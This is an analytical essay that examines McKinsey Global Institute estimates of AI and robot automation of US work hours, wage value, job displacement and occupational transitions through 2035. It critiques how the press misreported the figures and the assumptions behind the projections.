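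The late scenario's 57 percent and the early scenario's 65 percent are both based on 2024 technology. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so if MGI's ratings were right for 2024, they are probably too low for the end of 2026, at least for agents. Yee and colleagues put the share at 58 percent in the European edition of May 2026.

### What agents have done in companies

Yee and colleagues collected 80 cases of companies using AI and described four in detail, without naming the companies. One is a utility that receives more than seven million support calls a year. Its old automated phone system resolved about 10 percent of inquiries. AI agents now handle about 40 percent of the calls and resolve more than 80 percent of those without human help, so about a third of all calls never reach an employee. The average cost per call has fallen by about half.

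In the other three cases, people still do much of the work:

- A technology company uses agents to rank sales leads and contact customers, which saves its sales staff 30 to 50 percent of their time.
- A drug company uses AI to draft reports on clinical studies. Its writers spend nearly 60 percent less time on first drafts.
- A regional bank had each developer work with 15 to 20 agents to modernize old software. The agents' code was up to 70 percent accurate, and the bank estimates that it could save up to half of the hours if it extends the method to the whole project.

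These savings are large, but MGI's model counts every hour of an automatable activity. If agents saved only half the time on each activity that MGI assigns to them, their share of US work hours would fall from 44 to 22 percent. Better AI models should need less checking and correction, which would narrow this gap.

The four cases are also unlikely to be typical, since McKinsey selected them. Nearly 90 percent of companies in a McKinsey survey had invested in AI, but fewer than 40 percent reported measurable gains. Yee and colleagues suggest that many companies are still running trials or adding AI to single tasks when they should be redesigning whole workflows. That may be right, but the survey doesn't show whether the cause is poor management or technology that is less capable than MGI's ratings imply. The four cases also don't show how often a paying client would accept an agent's work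 if nobody had corrected it.

### The 40 percent of jobs

Yee and colleagues also sorted occupations into seven types, according to how much of the work people, agents and robots could each do.

| Type of occupation | Share of US workforce | Average pay | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | 34% | $71,000 | Nurses, firefighters |
| People and agents | 21% | $74,000 | Secondary school teachers, sales representatives |
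| People and robots | under 1% | $54,000 | Insulation workers |
| People, agents and robots | 5% | $60,000 | Receptionists, medical assistants |
| Mostly agents | 30% | $70,000 | Accountants, software developers, lawyers |
| Mostly robots | 8% | $42,000 | Welders, cooks |
| Agents and robots | 2% | $49,000 | Bakers, machine setters |

The last three types are the most automatable and together employ about 40 percent of the workforce. Robotics and Automation News (2025) correctly reported this figure as the share of jobs in highly automatable categories. Other outlets reported it as the share of jobs that machines could take. Workplace Insight ran the headline *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent of US jobs*, and Market Realist's *AI may hurt US jobs more than expected, McKinsey finds* (2025) said AI could fully take over more than 40 percent of jobs.

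HRreview's *AI could replace half of jobs, report warns* similarly misreported the 57 percent figure, turning half of the hours into half of the jobs. Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job*, distinguished hours from jobs. McKinsey had expected the confusion, and its article *The next competitive edge in business* calls the share of hours a "striking but easily misunderstood number".

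An occupation can be highly automatable and still grow. Software development is one of the occupations in which agents could do most of the work, yet in 2023 MGI projected rising demand for STEM professionals. Yee and colleagues also expect people will still have to direct the agents and check their work.

### Adoption of 27 percent by 2030

A sidebar in the 2025 report updates the 2023 projection of 29.5 percent. Yee and colleagues assume that machines will take over roughly 27 percent of current US work hours by 2030 in the midpoint scenario, with shares ranging from 20 percent in healthcare to 31 percent in manufacturing.

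The sidebar doesn't explain the decrease from 29.5 percent, and the two figures start from different years. The 2023 projection covers the eight years from 2022 to 2030, or 3.7 percentage points a year. The new one is based on the work hours of 2024, so it covers six years at 4.5 points a year. MGI may therefore expect automation to proceed at least as fast as it projected in 2023. Part of the increase in the yearly rate would arise anyway, because adoption on an S-shaped curve speeds up after a slow start.

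The mix of technologies has changed more than the total. In 2023, generative AI accounted for about a quarter of projected adoption, measured in work hours. In the 2025 report, it accounts for almost half of the value MGI expects from automation, $1.4 trillion of $2.9 trillion. The two shares are not directly comparable, partly because generative AI affects many well-paid occupations, which can make its share of dollars larger than its share of hours. But the difference is large enough to suggest that MGI now expects more from generative AI and less from older technology.

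The estimates are still very uncertain. For each of about 6,800 skills, Yee and colleagues calculated the share of the associated work that machines could take over by 2030. For the median skill, the share is 28 percent in the midpoint scenario and 51 percent in the early one. Yee and colleagues do not show the late scenario, which the widely quoted 2017 range also omits.

### How 27 percent becomes $2.9 trillion

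The $2.9 trillion a year is the current cost, in wages, of the hours that machines would take over. For each occupation o, MGI multiplies the number of workers E(o) by the average annual wage w(o) and by the projected adoption d(o):

V = Σ E(o) × w(o) × d(o).

Since average adoption is 27 percent, the result implies total wages of a little under $11 trillion. A sector's contribution depends on both its total wages and its rate of automation. Healthcare has the lowest rate but contributes $351 billion, more than manufacturing's $250 billion, because its total wages are much larger.

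This estimate counts the full value of the automated work. It does not measure extra economic output, because it leaves out the cost of buying and running the machines and anything new that workers produce in the time they save. If an insurer automates $1 million of clerical work with software that costs $400,000 a year, MGI counts $1 million. The insurer saves $600,000 if it cuts the clerks' hours, but loses $400,000 if it keeps paying them and finds nothing useful for them to do. Yee and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on GDP depends on how the economy uses the freed resources, which they did not study.

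MGI's 2023 estimate of economic potential, unlike the 2025 one, valued all the hours that technology could automate, without setting a date for their automation. By that method, the US figure in the 2025 report would be $6.4 trillion, more than twice the published figure. The worldwide value by the same method rose from about $26 trillion to $28.7 trillion, or about 10 percent. Higher wages could explain part of this increase, because the method values each hour at what employers pay for it.

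### From half of all hours to 36 million jobs

*Workforce in motion* extends the projections to 2035. Estrada (2026) reported in *Fortune* that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade, and about 80 percent of the hours in office and administrative support.

"Could automate" more likely refers to adoption than to technical potential. MGI already put the technical potential of 2024 technology at 57 percent, so "more than half" would be an oddly low estimate of the potential in 2035. But it is close to the 48 percent adoption that Hazan and colleagues projected for the United States in that year.

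Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation could reduce the demand for labor by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs. They say 11 million workers are about 7 percent of current employees, which implies a workforce of about 157 million. Half of that workforce's hours would equal the work of about 79 million full-time employees, more than twice the 36 million. The 2017 report would have counted all 79 million as displaced workers.

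The difference comes from the assumption that automation does not reduce the demand for labor one for one. If machines take over exactly half of all hours, the average conversion rate is

36 million ÷ 79 million ≈ 0.46.

Every 100 automated hours reduce the demand for labor by about 46 hours. If machines take over 55 percent of hours, the reduction is about 42 hours.

There are good reasons for a rate below 1. Estrada, Ramírez and colleagues expect AI to assist managers and lawyers more often than it replaces them, because their work depends on judgment and accountability. As with the hypothetical claims clerk, some of the saved time also goes to checking the AI's output or to work that had been postponed.

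But the report's main conclusion depends on the conversion rate. MGI expects growth to create demand for about 41 million jobs, 5 million more than automation removes. If the rate were 0.52 instead of 0.46, automation would also remove about 41 million jobs, leaving no surplus. Nobody can observe this rate directly, and it could change as agents improve. For example, companies that now need a lawyer to check every contract may later need one to check only a sample.

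### Where the 41 million jobs come from

Catlin, a director of MGI, and Eric Kutcher, who chairs McKinsey in North America, presented the results in *Fortune* under the headline *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Catlin, 2026). The headline overstates AI's role, because Ramírez and colleagues attribute the new demand to the broader economy as well as to AI. An aging population needs more care, people with higher incomes buy more services, and the country has to modernize its infrastructure. Many of these jobs would appear without AI, though data centers and other parts of the AI industry add to them.

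Ramírez and colleagues also expect AI to create jobs that nobody can yet imagine. Earlier technologies created such jobs, but this part of the estimate is the hardest to check because there is no list of occupations to compare it with.

In *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, Gioino (2026) asked the urbanist Richard Florida for an outside view. Florida pointed out that most people once worked in agriculture, which now employs about 1 percent of the workforce, and predicted that many displaced service workers would find jobs in fitness and other wellness businesses. The history of farming shows that an economy can replace most of its jobs over several generations, but it is of little help in judging whether office clerks can find comparable work within ten years.

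The report's optimism also depends on demographics. Ramírez and colleagues expect the United States to have more jobs in 2035 than today but fewer workers. A labor shortage would help displaced workers find jobs, but it would also raise wages, which in MGI's model makes automation profitable sooner.

### The 11 million workers who change occupation

About 11 million workers in shrinking occupations may have to change occupations. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast automation proceeds and how it affects demand. It is far below 36 million because much of the adjustment happens within occupations.

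Ramírez and colleagues describe the change as potentially the largest and most sustained transformation of the workforce in US history. The number of moves alone does not support this description. Eleven million moves in a decade is 1.1 million a year, fewer than the roughly 1.9 million a year that MGI calculated for 2016 to 2019, although MGI may have counted those moves differently.

The stronger support is that about 770,000 people a year would have to move from one broad occupational group to another, such as from retail to healthcare, which Catlin writes is 3.6 times the historical rate. About 788,000 workers a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022, according to Gioino, but under MGI's projection, almost the same pace would have to last a decade.

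Only one worker in seven has what MGI calls a direct pathway, a move to a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of pay. Almost half face an "unpaved" one, with large skill gaps, lower wages or additional credentials. Catlin gives three examples:

- An administrative assistant already does tasks that occupy about 58 percent of a project manager's work, and the new job pays more. However, many employers ask for a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate.
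- A packager has about 52 percent of the skills needed in production fabrication. The job pays more and requires no credential, but the packager has to learn mechanical assembly and how to use new equipment.
- A dishwasher has only about 20 percent of the skills of a home health aide and needs a month of instruction to become certified. The reward may be small, since 92 percent of healthcare support jobs are in the lowest two fifths of the wage distribution.

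Yee and colleagues reported that more than 70 percent of the skills employers seek are used in both automatable and non-automatable work. Many of these are general skills, such as communication and problem-solving, so a dishwasher who has them may still not know how to take a patient's blood pressure.

About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential, but it is legally required for only 38 percent. Employers could drop the requirement for the other 47 percent. Distance is a harder barrier to remove because, according to Gioino, 76 percent of growing jobs cannot be done remotely.

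The need to change occupation would fall mostly on low-paid workers, who are 7.6 times as likely as higher-paid workers to need a new one. Black and Latino workers are about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need one (Gioino, 2026). In the 2025 report, by contrast, the largest group of highly automatable occupations pays $70,000 on average. Accountants and lawyers have many automatable hours, but MGI expects the largest job losses in office support. Technical potential is therefore a poor guide to who will have to change occupation.

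### Employment among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, is the best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment, and Yee and colleagues cite it. The paper found that employment fell 13 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, HRreview reported. Older workers in the same fields did not experience the same decline.

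The comparison by age makes some other explanations less likely. If demand for an occupation had collapsed, experienced workers should have suffered too. AI could plausibly affect beginners first, because it is good at the routine drafting and coding that employers give them and worse at work that depends on years of experience.

But employers who want to cut costs for any reason often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so a slowdown in the technology industry could also hit young programmers hardest. Some of the weakness in the market for educated workers also predates generative AI. Yee and colleagues note that the extra pay from a college degree has been flat since about 2010. The 13 percent fall is consistent with an effect of AI, but the difference between age groups can't establish how much of it AI caused.

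Employment has grown in other exposed occupations. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by more than 50 percent since 2016, while introducing hundreds of AI models to help analyze scans. Hospitals needed more scans read, and the models did not take over the rest of a radiologist's work.

Neither case directly tests MGI's projection for 2035, but the Stanford finding reveals a weakness in it. MGI projects demand for whole occupations. If a company keeps its ten senior accountants but stops hiring trainees, the number of accountants falls slowly at first, and few existing accountants have to change occupation. Graduates who never get a first job lose out, but a count of workers leaving shrinking occupations does not include them.
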